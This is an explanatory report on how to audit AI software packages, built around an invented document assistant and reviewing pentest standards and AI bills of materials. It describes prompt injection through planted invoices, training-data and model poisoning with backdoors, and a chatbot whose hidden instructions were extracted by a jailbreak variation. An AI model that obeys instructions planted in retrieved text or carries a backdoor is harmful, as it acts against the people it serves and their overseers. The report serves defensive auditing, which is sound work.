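# Standardised security audit formats for AI software packages

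## AI packages and the purpose of a security audit

An AI package is a distributable unit of software that contains or loads a machine-learning model, along with its code, dependencies, model files, prompts and tool connections. A security audit examines a stated version of the package against stated requirements and produces a report that others can check. Security firms have audited ordinary software for decades, and much of their method also applies to AI packages. Some of it does not, because many of the weaknesses an attacker can exploit in an AI package lie outside the source code. There is not yet an accepted audit format that covers the whole package.

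The terminology is still settling. SPDX, an open standard for describing software components, has a profile for "AI software packages", and its *AI* page lists software, models and datasets among the artefacts of such packages. According to *SPDX 3.0 AI Package*, a short guide to the profile's main record type, a record of this type can describe either an AI application or a trained model. Because "AI package" can mean a whole product or a single model file, an auditor has to say which the report covers.

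### Where the behaviour comes from

For example, a company might install a document assistant to answer its staff's questions. The package could contain Python code, a file holding a general model that the supplier fine-tuned (trained further) for this task, a document store that the assistant searches before it answers, and a tool that writes to the company's ticket system.

If the Python code mishandles a date, an auditor can find the line responsible. But no line of code makes the assistant obey one sentence in a document and ignore another. That tendency comes from the model weights, the learned numbers that determine what a model does, which suppliers usually ship as one or more large files. *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* (Allahbakhsh, Bahari and Attar Raouf, 2026) describes learned behaviour as depending on software logic without being reducible to it. The same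 model may answer differently when the prompt, the sampling settings, the retrieved documents or the earlier conversation change.

NIST's *AI RMF 1.0*, the 2023 risk management framework from the US standards institute, adds that changes during training, deliberate or accidental, can fundamentally alter how a system performs. It also says that developers cannot document AI work to the standard of conventional engineering except in the simplest cases, and that testers have trouble deciding what to test. An auditor can therefore compare the code in two releases of the invented assistant and find no difference, even though the supplier has changed its behaviour by replacing the weights. New files in the document store can change the answers without a new release.

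The auditor may not be able to inspect the model itself. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, NIST's taxonomy of attacks (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), notes that developers can publish a model's weights or keep the model on their own servers and sell access through an interface. It uses this distinction to classify attackers by whether they can alter the model's parameters or only send queries. The same distinction applies to auditors. If the invented assistant called a hosted model, the auditor could send it questions and read the answers, but could not inspect the weights or the training data, and would have to trust the provider that the model used in March was the same one used in January.

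An AI package is still software. Bezombes, Brunessaux and Cadzow (2023) started from this premise in *Cybersecurity of AI and Standardisation*, a study for the EU's cybersecurity agency, and argued that existing security standards can cover part of the risk if someone explains how to apply them to AI. They found gaps in tracing where data and AI components come from, and in metrics for properties such as robustness.

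### The attacks an audit looks for

Prompt injection is text from an attacker that a model follows as if it were an instruction. The attacker may type it in directly or plant it in a document or web page that the model later reads. Vassilev and colleagues attribute the weakness to language models receiving data and instructions through the same channel, a flaw similar to the one behind decades of SQL injection attacks on databases.

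Poisoning happens during training. In data poisoning, the attacker controls part of the training data, for example by buying lapsed web domains that a published dataset still links to. In model poisoning, the attacker tampers with the model's parameters. Researchers have shown that a backdoor planted this way can survive fine-tuning by people who download the model. The invented assistant could contain such a backdoor, because its supplier started from somebody else's model.

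Evasion attacks alter a model's input rather than the model itself, so that an image classifier mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit sign. Extraction attacks try to obtain training data, hidden prompts, or enough information about the weights to copy the model. Malicious model files are an older kind of attack. Some file formats can run code when a program loads them, so loading a model from an untrustworthy supplier can run malicious code on the computer before anyone uses the model.

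Several of these attacks succeed without breaking into anything. Allahbakhsh and colleagues give the example of an assistant in a security operations centre that retrieves a document with planted instructions, downgrades a serious incident and never alerts a human analyst. Not every bad answer counts as a successful attack, so they set four conditions: a feasible route for the attacker, an explicit threat model (a statement of what the attacker can do), an observable behaviour of the system, and a violation of something the system is meant to achieve. A clumsy summary would not meet these conditions, but an invoice in the invented assistant's document store that causes it to open a false ticket would.

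Conventional security has shared labels for flaws, which audit reports use. CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) gives each specific vulnerability a public identifier. CWE (Common Weakness Enumeration) catalogues types of weakness. CVSS (the Common Vulnerability Scoring System) rates severity from 0 to 10. If one release of a model-loading library runs code hidden in a model file, that flaw can receive its own CVE number. Its type is CWE-502, "deserialization of untrusted data", and a CVSS score rates its severity. A model's tendency to follow planted instructions is harder to label this way, because the SPDX specification text from OMG, a standards consortium, describes a CVE entry as an identifier for "a specific software flaw", and no particular line of code is at fault.

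### Audits, scans, tests and certificates

People use "audit" loosely for several quite different services. NIST's glossary defines an *audit* more strictly, as a systematic, independent and documented process that gathers evidence and evaluates it against criteria. An organisation can audit itself or have an outsider do it, so a reader can't tell from the word alone how independent the auditor was. NIST's entry for *security audit* adds recommendations for any changes the examination shows are needed.

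A vulnerability scan relies on automatic tools. *The Simulated Security Assessment Ecosystem* (Knowles, Baron and McGarr, 2016) reported that the industry had not fully settled how much human checking turns a scan into an assessment, or an assessment into a penetration test. The usual distinction is that a penetration test includes an actual attack. The UK National Cyber Security Centre's *CHECK penetration testing* page defines the test as "attempting to breach some, or all, of that system's security" with an adversary's tools and techniques.

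The term "red team" is more confusing because it has two meanings. In conventional security, it means a longer exercise with more freedom of action. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) counts phishing, attempts to enter buildings, and tests of whether the defenders detect and respond to the attack as part of this exercise. The glossary of Vassilev and colleagues defines AI red teaming as a structured effort to find flaws in an AI system, often by adversarial methods. Under that definition, a supplier could say a model "passed red teaming" after one afternoon of testing with hostile prompts.

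Certification is a formal statement that something, often a company, conforms to a standard. For example, according to *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026), ISO/IEC 42001 covers how an organisation sets up policy, roles, supplier oversight and internal audit for AI. A supplier could hold that certificate and still ship a release of the invented assistant that follows instructions in every invoice it reads.

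| Activity | What it delivers | Who usually receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Automated scan | A list of possible weaknesses, including false alarms | The development team |
| Penetration test | Attack paths that worked, their impact, and remedies | The system's owner |
| Red-team exercise (conventional sense) | An account of whether attackers reached a goal and whether anyone noticed | The organisation's security leadership |
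| Certification | A certificate of conformity to a named standard | Customers and regulators |
| Security audit | A judgement on each stated requirement for a stated version, with evidence | Maintainers, buyers, regulators and their tools |

An audit can, and probably should, include both a scan and a penetration test. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends making active adversarial testing the core of audits for security risks, rather than relying on checklist reviews alone. The *AI security testing* guide from OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, divides AI testing into conventional penetration testing, validation of the model against its acceptance criteria (which can reveal that poisoning has permanently altered it), and simulated attacks on the model. An auditor who does only the first tests the Python code and the servers around the invented assistant, but not the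 model itself.

Testers also need to repeat the simulated attacks, because the same attack can fail once and succeed on the next attempt. *AVISE* (2026), which presents a framework for evaluating the security of AI systems, cites earlier work that found most security test frameworks for language models treat each run as an isolated event. OWASP therefore asks testers of AI agents to report how often a finding reproduces instead of a single pass or fail.

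### Who reads the report

A finding records one weakness, with its evidence, severity and suggested remedy. The maintainer has to reproduce each finding and then fix it. To support this, Allahbakhsh and colleagues want the record to include the vulnerable condition, the attacker's capabilities, the steps, the resulting state of the system and the conditions under which the attack works. The same record can later be used to check that the repair held. The market survey *Analysis and recommendations for standardization in penetration testing and vulnerability assessment* reports that clients of conventional penetration testers have also asked for root causes instead of spot fixes. In the invented assistant, a spot fix would block the phrase the auditor planted in the invoice but leave the root cause, which is that text from a document can trigger a write to the ticket system without anyone's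 approval.

A buyer mostly wants to know whether the report applies to the exact version and configuration on offer, and what the auditor did not examine. An audit of the invented assistant with its ticket tool switched off is of little use to a company that plans to switch it on. OWASP treats gaps in coverage as findings, which suits buyers. The people who sign the contract are often not engineers. NIST describes procurement staff as having financial, legal or policy authority, and warns that third-party technology may be opaque and may come from a supplier with a different tolerance for risk.

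Regulators need to be able to trace each requirement to the evidence that it has been met, and they need some assurance about who did the audit. In *AI Security Priorities*, an agenda drawn from interviews and a workshop with more than 20 leaders and experts, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) find that regulators currently lack ways to evaluate compliance with AI security standards and companies lack ways to demonstrate it. They fear that weak protocols would turn audits into box-checking, and they propose rotating assessors and separating audit from advisory work. Three of the authors work for Irregular, a company that sells such assessments, and the paper discloses that its recommendations could expand the company's market. This is a reason to treat their case for more auditing with care, but it is less of a concern for their proposals on independence, which would also constrain Irregular.

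Automated tools can do little with audit findings written as prose, such as "largely resistant to prompt injection". For example, a build system that rejects any package with an unresolved finding above a certain severity needs the package's name and version, a cryptographic hash that ties the report to one exact file, and the severity and status of each finding in fields whose names never change.

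### What a standard could fix

A call for standard audits can mean that every auditor should follow the same procedure, test the same requirements, use the same severity scale or write the same kind of file. A standards body can standardise any one of these without standardising the others.

NIST's older guide to security testing, SP 800-115, standardises the testing procedure, from planning to advice on mitigation. OWASP's Artificial Intelligence Security Verification Standard (AISVS) lists the requirements to test. CVSS is a scale for rating the severity of vulnerabilities, and SPDX standardises the file format for describing components, which is one part of an audit.

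Two security audits can use the same file format and check the same requirement but reach different results. Suppose two auditors test an AI assistant against the requirement that retrieved text must never trigger a write to the ticket system. The first runs the attack once, sees it fail and records a pass, while the second runs it 100 times, sees it succeed 7 times and records a failure. Software can read both files, but a buyer who receives only the first will believe the assistant is safe. Even if both auditors had run the attack 100 times, they could disagree about whether 7 successes make the problem moderate or critical.

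Which of the four should come first is partly an empirical question, and the best evidence comes from conventional penetration testing. Knowles and colleagues interviewed 54 providers, clients and coordinating bodies, mostly in the UK. They concluded that the main problems were in scoping and reporting, where clients received ambiguous and inconsistent services, and that a standard for the testing itself was not the chief need. One of the three authors worked for the British Standards Institution, which has an interest in new standards, so the paper's advice against the kind most people expected is somewhat more credible.

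This result probably does not carry over fully to AI. Gekker and colleagues report that the field has no consensus on what to test and that many AI-specific attacks lack reliable testing tools. They consider some parts of the assessment ready for standardisation now and others unsolved research problems. They see extending penetration tests to the infrastructure around a model as fairly straightforward, but judging whether a model's internal behaviour conforms to stated safety properties as hard. Scoping rules and report formats therefore seem safer to standardise first, and the procedure for behavioural tests is the most likely to need revision. Gekker and colleagues also call for studies of whether different assessors reach consistent results on AI systems, which would be much easier to run with a common file format.

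## The audit procedure taken from conventional security testing

Security testers had documented audit procedures long before anyone needed to audit a language model. The four documents that matter most for AI packages are NIST's SP 800-115, the Penetration Testing Execution Standard (PTES), OWASP's Web Security Testing Guide and the Common Criteria. An auditor can reuse much of them unchanged, but they rely on assumptions about software that a model often doesn't meet.

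### The four documents

*Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (SP 800-115; Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues, 2008) describes three ways of gathering evidence: testing the system, examining its documents and settings, and interviewing the people who run it. It divides a penetration test into planning, discovery, attack and reporting. The guide deals mainly with networks and covers application testing only in a short appendix, because Scarfone and colleagues considered the subject too complex to include in full. It replaced a 2003 guide to network testing, and NIST's catalogue still lists the September 2008 version, with no successor.

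PTES began in 2009, when a group of practitioners disagreed about the value of penetration tests. PTES's *FAQ* attributes low-quality work to the lack of a standard and says that clients should be able to demand a baseline. Kennedy (2011), a member of the group, announced the first public draft in March 2011 in *The Penetration Testing Execution Standard (PTES) Alpha Released*. The standard covers an engagement from the first conversation with the client to the report, with a separate phase for what an attacker could do after getting in. PTES's overview page, *The Penetration Testing Execution Standard*, calls the text version 1.0 and says that a version 2.0 with levels of testing intensity will come "soon", but no second version seems to have followed.

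OWASP's *Web Security Testing Guide* is a catalogue of tests for web applications. Version 4.2 is the stable release, and OWASP is developing version 5.0. Each test has an identifier, so testers can cite exactly which tests they ran. Because the identifiers may change between releases, OWASP advises writers to include the version. For example, WSTG-v41-INFO-02 always refers to the second information-gathering test in version 4.1.

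The Common Criteria, which ISO and IEC publish as ISO/IEC 15408 and revised in 2022, are a framework for evaluating products. A protection profile lists the security requirements for a type of product, such as firewalls. A security target lists the security claims made for one product, and a laboratory checks the product against them. The evaluation assurance level, from 1 to 7, shows buyers how deep the check went, so a product with modest claims can earn a high level. Level 1 consists mostly of functional testing, while level 7 requires a formally verified design. The framework suits AI packages in one respect, since it applies to a product. Bezombes and colleagues point out that ISO/IEC 27001, the better-known standard for managing information security, applies to a whole organisation and can't be used to determine which measures a given system needs.

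### From rules of engagement to retest

Suppose a firm audits the hypothetical document assistant as if it contained no model. The firm finds that staff can upload a file whose name makes the server save it in the wrong folder. Testers call this flaw path traversal.

| Phase | Document | Entry in the invented audit |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Assessment plan or rules of engagement | Test the upload service and the Python code, but not the payroll database |
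| Discovery | List of suspected weaknesses | The upload service may accept file names containing "../" |
| Attack | Activity log, with evidence | At 14:10 a tester uploads "../settings.txt" and overwrites a file outside the upload folder |
| Reporting | Final report | Path traversal: the service never checks file names |
| Repair | Plan of action and milestones | The developers add a check by 1 March |
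| Retest | Updated plan, with the result | The server refuses the same upload |

No testing takes place during planning. Scarfone and colleagues say the plan should list the systems in scope, those the testers must leave alone, and who is authorised to test. It must also cover sensitive data and what happens if the testers cause an incident or find a real intruder. If another company owns part of the network, that company usually has to consent in writing. Rules of engagement contain the same information and also authorise acts that company policy normally forbids, such as breaking into a server. The pre-engagement topics in PTES also include commercial matters, such as payment terms and the tendency of a project's scope to grow after the parties agree the price.

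During discovery, testers map the machines and services and compare them with databases of known vulnerabilities. Scanners do this quickly but raise many false alarms, and manual testing can find obscure weaknesses that they miss. In the attack phase, testers establish which suspected vulnerabilities are real. This often gives them access to something new, and they then return to discovery. For every step they log the time, their name, the machines involved, the tool and the command. The log helps the owner tell the testers apart from a real attacker, and it protects the testers if somebody blames them for an outage.

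Testers also look for causes. PTES's *Reporting* treats a missing patch on a Windows machine as a symptom of a systemic problem, the company's lack of an effective process for installing patches, and includes the rule that "Root Cause is never a patch". In the invented audit, the developers can add the missing check in an afternoon, but the cause may be that nobody reviews code that handles uploads.

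The report usually has two parts because executives and engineers need different things from it. PTES puts the purpose of the test, an overall risk rating, statistics on the findings and a prioritised plan of repairs in an executive summary. The technical part covers the people, scope and approach, the weaknesses the testers suspected, the attacks they tried, the access they gained and the likely damage to the business. It also includes targets they failed to break into and defences that worked. OWASP's *WSTG*, in version 4.1, suggests a separate heading for limitations, such as restrictions on method or technical trouble during the test, and a buyer should probably read that part first.

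After the report, the owner draws up a plan of action with tasks, resources and dates. Scarfone and colleagues recommend trying each fix on a test system before installing it on the live one. The owner can then ask staff to sign a statement that they did the work, which is cheap but risky, or have the testers check it. Scarfone and colleagues require testers who check the work to perform "a mirror copy of the original test". This is easy when the finding involves a file name, because the tester can repeat the upload and close the finding if the server refuses it.

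### What the procedure assumes

Repeating one upload can settle the matter because ordinary software mostly meets six assumptions:

- The tester can define the correct output.
- The same input gives the same output.
- The logic is in the source code.
- The system has explicit boundaries.
- A finding has a cause that someone can locate.
- A patch closes the finding.

NVISO's *Why the pentesting playbook doesn’t fit*, an article by a penetration testing manager at a security firm, covers the assumptions about outputs, repeatability, source code and boundaries, and argues that AI systems break most of them. The assumptions about causes and patches are implicit in how conventional testers analyse and retest their findings. The earlier example, in which a planted invoice makes the invented assistant open a false ticket, shows how well all six apply.

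Conventional testing assumes that the correct output is known. NVISO contrasts a discount function, which must return 10 when given 100, with a request to summarise meeting notes, which has many acceptable answers. This is a serious problem for quality testing but a less serious one for security testing, because the auditor often needs to define only what must not happen. For example, an auditor can see that a ticket exists which no employee requested, without knowing the ideal summary of the invoice. The problem is worse when the harm is in the wording. If the assistant paraphrases a confidential document, for instance, a search for the original text would miss it.

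**Repeatability.** Most language models choose their words partly at random, so the same planted invoice may work in one test and fail in the next with nothing changed. Conventional testers face a similar problem with race conditions, which an attacker can exploit only at the right moment. NVISO notes that testers can make runs easier to repeat by fixing the random seed and setting the temperature, which controls how much the output varies, to zero. But customers may not run the assistant with those settings, and OWASP tells testers to use the production configuration. The assumption of repeatability does hold for some AI packages, such as an image classifier with fixed weights, which can give the same answer to the same picture every time.

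Scarfone and colleagues consider reading the source code more efficient than testing from outside when the target is a custom application. An auditor can't read model weights this way, so the more efficient method is unavailable for the part of the package that determines whether it follows the invoice's instructions. Common Criteria evaluators would have the same problem. From level 4 upwards they examine source code as well as design documents, and a file of weights would give them very little to check a claim against.

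**Boundaries.** A conventional plan can define its scope with a list of network addresses. The invented assistant's document store also has an address, but the attack arrives in a supplier's emailed invoice, which the server correctly accepts. The boundary that matters most to the auditor is between trusted and untrusted text, and it doesn't exist inside the model because instructions and data arrive through the same channel. Legal boundaries are easier to draw. If the assistant used a hosted model, the provider would be in much the same position as the owner of a third-party network, and the auditor should get its written consent before attacking.

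Scarfone and colleagues list common targets such as insecure default settings, buffer overflows and wrong file permissions, each of which a developer can trace to a setting or a piece of code. NVISO warns that tracing a model's failure to its training data, weights or input may take specialised tools and people from several teams, who may still find nothing a developer can edit. However, the auditor can usually find a cause outside the model that a developer can change, such as the missing approval step for tickets.

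The assumption about patches does the most damage when it fails, because the test can still pass. If the supplier fine-tunes the model until the planted invoice no longer works, the mirror copy of the test passes, but an attacker who words the instruction differently may still get a ticket. NVISO describes a team that added known jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions) to its test suite before launching a chatbot. Two days after the launch, a user extracted the chatbot's hidden instructions with a variation that wasn't in the suite. The article doesn't name the team, so the story is hard to check, but the mechanism is plausible.

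The tester can check a patch outside the model directly. If the supplier makes the ticket tool refuse any write without human approval, the tester can send the tool an unapproved write, bypassing the model, and see whether it is refused. OWASP recommends testing tool permissions this way and warns that a rule which exists only in the model's instructions will not hold against prompt injection. A person who approves 200 tickets a day may still approve the false one, and OWASP lists such approval fatigue among the things to test.

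### Where conventional tests still work

Most of the code around a model still meets the assumptions of conventional security testing. NVISO keeps conventional tests for authentication, input validation, output filtering and rate limits. OWASP treats document parsers and the document store's interface as ordinary targets that can have the same kinds of flaws as any other application, including path traversal. These tests have definite answers, but each leaves a related question about the model or its users unanswered.

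| Part of the invented assistant | Test with a definite answer | What the test leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Login | The server refuses a request without a valid session | Whether the assistant misuses its own valid account |
| Document parser | A malformed PDF neither crashes the parser nor runs code | Whether a well-formed PDF contains a planted instruction |
| Rate limit of 100 requests a minute | The server refuses request 101 | Whether one request can tie up the model for a long time |
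| Document search | A search under one user's account returns none of another user's private files | Whether a file the user may read contains an attack |
| Ticket tool | The tool refuses a write without approval | Whether a person approves a false ticket |

A control such as the rate limit can pass its test and still give less protection than it would in ordinary software. A limit on the number of requests does little against "sponge examples", which Bezombes and colleagues describe as inputs that an attacker designs to make a model compute for as long as possible.

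OWASP advises testers to check document search by querying the search index directly from different users' accounts. The test fails if the index returns a passage that the user has no right to see, even if the model then declines to repeat it, because the data has already crossed the access boundary. An auditor who used only the chat window would see the refusal and might record a pass.

### Whether AI needs a different kind of testing

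Bezombes and colleagues treat AI as software and argue that existing standards mainly need guidance on applying them to AI. Data poisoning is one of their examples. Software quality standards already cover data manipulation, which includes poisoning, but they never mention poisoning, so an engineer may not realise that the measures apply. A document explaining the connection would solve this and be far quicker to produce than a new standard.

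They also admit that guidance will not always be enough. Good practice in software quality may be hard to apply to an opaque model. Exhaustive testing is difficult because a machine-learning system accepts such a wide range of inputs, and a small change to an input can produce a large change in the output. Research on several attacks is still too unsettled to standardise, and researchers' results are often impossible to compare. The study dates from March 2023, and many of its examples concern classifiers, which label images or sort records. It hardly covers tools that act on a model's instructions, such as the invented assistant's ticket writer.

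The opposing view is that AI systems need a different kind of testing. NVISO argues that auditors should set bounds on a system's behaviour and test whether they hold, instead of trying to cover every path through it. It also calls for several layers of defence, because no single measure stops prompt injection. Kemp's *Security audits on artificial intelligence systems* similarly contrasts AI audits with traditional ones, which deal mainly with well-documented vulnerabilities, and makes continuous monitoring part of the audit.

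The evidence for this view is weaker than the argument. NVISO, which sells security testing, relies on the chatbot story and on figures such as a 540% rise in 2025 in valid prompt-injection reports on bug bounty platforms, where companies pay outsiders for finding flaws. More AI products and more people looking for flaws could explain that rise. It doesn't show that a competent conventional audit would have missed the flaws.

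The two positions overlap more than they seem to. NVISO keeps the conventional tests for the code around the model, and Bezombes and colleagues concede that the model itself causes trouble. OWASP's general approach to AI security testing also follows a familiar sequence, from objectives and scope through threats, attack scenarios and test execution to repairs and a retest. The phases and most of the documents therefore carry over, but what counts as evidence changes, most of all at the retest. For the path traversal flaw, one refused upload was enough to confirm the repair. For the planted invoice, a single refusal still counts as evidence if the supplier moves the control into ordinary code. If the supplier changes only the model, the auditor has to repeat the attack many times, in wordings the supplier has not seen, and even a clean result supports only a claim about how often the attack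 works.

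## Setting the scope and listing the components

The auditor and the supplier of an AI package have to agree on exactly what the audit covers, and a component list is the most practical place to record most of that agreement. A list of network addresses can't define the scope, because a new model file, a different setting or an extra tool can change a test result while every address stays the same. A component list is usually called a software bill of materials, or SBOM. It identifies each part of a program in machine-readable form, and an SBOM for AI also covers models and datasets.

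### The example package

In the invented example, a supplier sells version 2.4.1 of a document assistant to a company whose 600 employees ask it about contracts, invoices and internal policies. The package has about 9,000 lines of Python and uses 85 open-source libraries. Its main model has 8 billion weights in a 16-gigabyte file. To make this model, the supplier downloaded a general model published by another company and fine-tuned it on 12,000 question-and-answer pairs.

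A second, much smaller model turns text into lists of numbers, which lets the assistant find passages close in meaning to a question. The document store holds 40,000 files, and about 50 more arrive each day, including invoices emailed by outside companies. The system prompt is a set of hidden instructions for how the main model should behave. The ticket tool can create and edit tickets from the assistant's own account without anyone's approval.

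### What the audit covers

An auditor can test the package as the supplier ships it or as one customer runs it. A report on the shipped package is useful to every customer, but the auditor has to test it with made-up documents and default settings. A report on one customer's installation covers the real documents, accounts and approval rules, but is less useful to other customers.

Whether a flaw appears in the report can depend on whether auditors test the package alone or in a customer's installation. Suppose the package includes a tool that can create tickets without approval. An audit of the package alone would report this as a flaw, but a customer whose ticket system holds every new ticket for review has already dealt with most of the problem. A sensible compromise is to test the package in a reference installation and describe that installation in the report, so that customers can see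 where their own differs.

The scope must also specify the model version and its settings. A version name isn't enough, since a supplier can replace the file behind the name. The invented assistant runs at a temperature of 0.7 and gives the model the five passages that best match each question. A planted invoice that ranks fourth would therefore reach the model, but it wouldn't if the limit were two. An auditor who tested with a limit of two could pass an assistant that would fail with the settings customers use.

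Tools and data sources need the same care, because auditors can easily list a tool as an output and forget that it is also an input. The invented assistant has to read a ticket before editing it, and some tickets contain text that customers wrote. An attacker's instructions can therefore reach the model through the ticket system, as well as through the document store and the chat window. If the scope covers only instructions planted in documents, the audit won't test for instructions planted in tickets.

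### What the auditor can see

An auditor with black-box access to the hypothetical assistant can use only its interface to ask questions, upload documents and watch which tickets appear. The source code shows how the program assembles the model's input and calls the ticket tool, so an auditor who reads it can find the missing approval step.

Nobody can read the weights in that way, but the auditor can check that the file is the one customers receive, and can run the model thousands of times on a separate computer without disturbing anyone. The weights also let the auditor calculate how small changes to an input shift the model's answer, and have a program use those calculations to search for attacks. Access to the training data lets the auditor look for planted examples and for personal information the model might repeat. In the invented case, the auditor can examine only the 12,000 fine-tuning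 pairs, because the supplier never had the general model's training data.

An auditor who has less access than the attacker may get a misleadingly clean result. Anyone can download the general model behind the invented assistant, develop attacks against it, and try the successful ones on the assistant. Vassilev and colleagues describe attacks that transfer from one model to another in this way. If the auditor had only the chat window and a few days, failed attacks would be weak evidence that the assistant could withstand an attacker with a copy of the general model and several months. The auditor should have at least the access that the scope assumes attackers have. If the supplier refuses, the report should state what the auditor could not see.

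### Listing attackers and attacks

The taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues (NIST AI 100-2) helps an auditor draw up the list of attacks. For generative models, it distinguishes four attacker goals: making the system unavailable, corrupting what it does, extracting private information, and getting round limits on what the model will produce. It also classifies attackers by what they control. For each form of control, an auditor can ask who has it in the system being audited and which of the four goals that person could reach.

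| What the attacker controls | Who has it in the invented case | Attack to include |
|---|---|---|
| Questions to the model | Any of the 600 employees | Extract passages from a file the employee may not read |
| Resources the model reads while running | Any company that emails an invoice | Plant an instruction that opens a false ticket |
| Training data | Whoever wrote the fine-tuning pairs | Plant examples that teach the model to obey a secret phrase |
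| The model itself | The general model's maker, or someone who can replace the file on the supplier's server | Ship weights with a backdoor |

Some rows are much harder to test than others. The planted invoice test takes an afternoon to set up, while finding a backdoor without knowing its secret phrase may be impossible. An auditor can reasonably leave the backdoor search out of scope, but has to say so in the report. Otherwise a buyer may assume that the auditor looked for backdoors and found none.

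MITRE ATLAS is organised around the stages of an attack. It is the AI counterpart to ATT&CK, an earlier and widely used catalogue of methods for attacking ordinary computer systems, also maintained by the US non-profit MITRE. ATLAS groups techniques under tactics, which are an attacker's immediate aims, such as getting initial access or stealing data. Each technique has an identifier (prompt injection is AML.T0051), and case studies show how attackers or researchers have combined techniques.

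For the planted invoice, an auditor can use ATLAS to consider the steps before and after the injection. The attacker has to learn that the company uses an assistant, get a document into the store, get the search to retrieve it, and get the model to call the ticket tool. The defender could stop the attack at any of these steps, and a test of the injection alone would miss three of them. The ATLAS identifiers also let two auditors compare coverage without arguing about names. But because ATLAS collects attacks that people have carried out or demonstrated, it will have little on new ones. An auditor who also uses the NIST categories is less likely to leave out a whole class of attacker.

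### The seven G7 clusters

*Software Bill of Materials for AI – Minimum Elements*, which the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group published in May 2026, is the most detailed official guide to what an AI component list should contain. The cybersecurity agencies of the seven countries wrote it with the European Commission. The guide lists 50 voluntary elements in seven clusters. The law firm Morgan Lewis suggests in *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026) that following the guide could help companies meet some obligations under the EU AI Act.

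The ten elements in the metadata cluster describe the list itself: who made it, when, with which tool, and with whose digital signature. An auditor should look first at the author and the "generation context", which records whether the list was made before, during or after the build. A list made from source code could miss a library that the build process adds later.

Nine elements cover the system as a whole, including its components, version and intended use. The data flow element is the most useful for planning attacks. The working group's examples of data flows include calls to outside services and messages between AI agents. For the invented assistant, the entry would show text moving from suppliers' emails to the document store, then the model, then the ticket system, which is the route the planted invoice takes.

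**Models.** The 13 elements here include name, producer, version, licence, training methods and hash. A hash is a short string that a program calculates from a file. Changing a single bit of the file gives a different hash, so the hash ties the audit to one exact set of weights. The working group's example allows hashing the weights, the model file or "other model related artifacts", so two honest authors could publish different hashes for the same model. An auditor should record which file the hash covers.

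This cluster also covers lineage, meaning which earlier model the supplier started from. If researchers later find a backdoor in the general model, customers of the invented assistant can see from its lineage that it may have the same backdoor. The working group put lineage in the free-text model description with capabilities and limitations, so it is hard for a program to extract.

**Datasets.** Ten elements apply to data for pre-training, fine-tuning and evaluation. The most important for security is provenance, which covers where the data came from, how it was collected, cleaned and labelled, and, if it is synthetic, how it was made. The auditor can use these details to identify who had a chance to poison the data. Other elements record the dataset's hash, its licence and whether it contains sensitive information.

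One element of the infrastructure cluster lists the software needed to run the system, such as frameworks and firmware, and the other links to a separate hardware list. Conventional vulnerability scanners can use much of this cluster without modification.

**Security properties.** The four elements are the security controls, any certifications, the producer's published contact file for reporting flaws, and a link to known vulnerabilities. An auditor should treat the listed controls as claims to test, because the invented supplier could truthfully list a "prompt injection filter" that stops only the phrases in its own test suite.

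**Performance indicators.** This cluster has one element for security metrics, such as robustness to manipulation, and one for operational figures, such as uptime. A robustness score is hard to use unless the supplier states which attacks it tried and how often.

The clusters have no named element for the system prompt or for settings such as temperature, although both can change the outcome of an attack. An auditor has to add them. For the invented package, a short version of the list could look like this, with only the start of each hash:

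| Component | Version | Hash (SHA-256) | Origin and notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python application | 2.4.1 | 3fa1… | Supplier |
| Open-source libraries | 85 entries in the full list | One each | Public package index |
| Main model | 2.4 | b7c9… | Supplier, fine-tuned from the general model |
| General model | 1.0 | 51e0… | Another company, which publishes the weights |
| General model's training data | Unknown | Unknown | Its maker has not disclosed it |
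| Fine-tuning pairs | 3 | e28d… | 9,000 from the supplier's staff, 3,000 from another AI model |
| Search model | 1.3 | 0d46… | A university research group |
| System prompt and settings | 17 | a915… | Supplier; temperature 0.7, five passages |
| Document store | Snapshot from the first day of the audit | 6bf3… | Reference installation, including outside invoices |
| Ticket tool | 1.2.0 | c07e… | Supplier; creates and edits tickets without approval |

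The document store will stop matching its hash on the second day, when another 50 files arrive. But if the supplier keeps a copy of the store from the first day, the auditor can use the hash to confirm that a later test runs on exactly the same files. The auditor should also ask about the 3,000 pairs from another model, since that model's maker now has some influence over the assistant's behaviour.

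### The general SBOM rules

The working group intends its elements to supplement those that *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026) sets out for ordinary software. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, published the document with 17 partner organisations on 29 July 2026 to replace a 2021 version. It specifies 17 data fields, nine about the list itself and eight about each component. Ten are new since 2021, including the component's hash and licence.

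CISA says these fields also apply to AI software, but it adds no AI-specific fields and refers readers to the G7 guide instead. A supplier could satisfy the general rules and still omit much of what an AI auditor needs, because CISA allows an SBOM to leave out files that aren't code. The invented supplier might argue that its system prompt and fine-tuning pairs aren't code.

CISA wants readers to be able to conclude that software is safe from a newly reported vulnerability if the affected component isn't on the list, so omissions can mislead them. Suppose the invented supplier listed its fine-tuned model but not the general model it was built on. If a backdoor were then reported in the general model, customers would search the list, find nothing and wrongly conclude that they were safe.

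CISA also asks authors to mark whether a missing value is unknown to them or being withheld. This is one of the most useful rules in either document for an auditor, who can negotiate for a withheld value but may need to investigate an unknown one independently. However, the rule applies only to the list's author, so the invented supplier can honestly mark the general model's training data as unknown even though the company that made the model knows what it used and has decided not to disclose it.

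The two documents differ on producers and dependencies. CISA wants a single producer for each component, to distinguish components with the same name. The G7 working group allows several producers for a model, because one company may do the pre-training and another the fine-tuning. CISA defines a dependency as a component that another one needs to work, whereas the G7 definition includes a component that derives from another. The invented main model runs without the general model's file, so the general model might not count as a dependency under CISA's wording. An auditor who wants lineage should therefore ask for the G7 version.

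### SPDX and CycloneDX

Neither document prescribes a file format. CISA names SPDX and CycloneDX as the two widely used formats and asks organisations to accept either. Rajbahadur, Gallaba and colleagues (2025) report in *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* that companies often choose SPDX for licences, provenance and governance, and CycloneDX for managing vulnerabilities and automated builds. Several of these researchers helped write the AI part of SPDX, but they acknowledge CycloneDX as a credible alternative.

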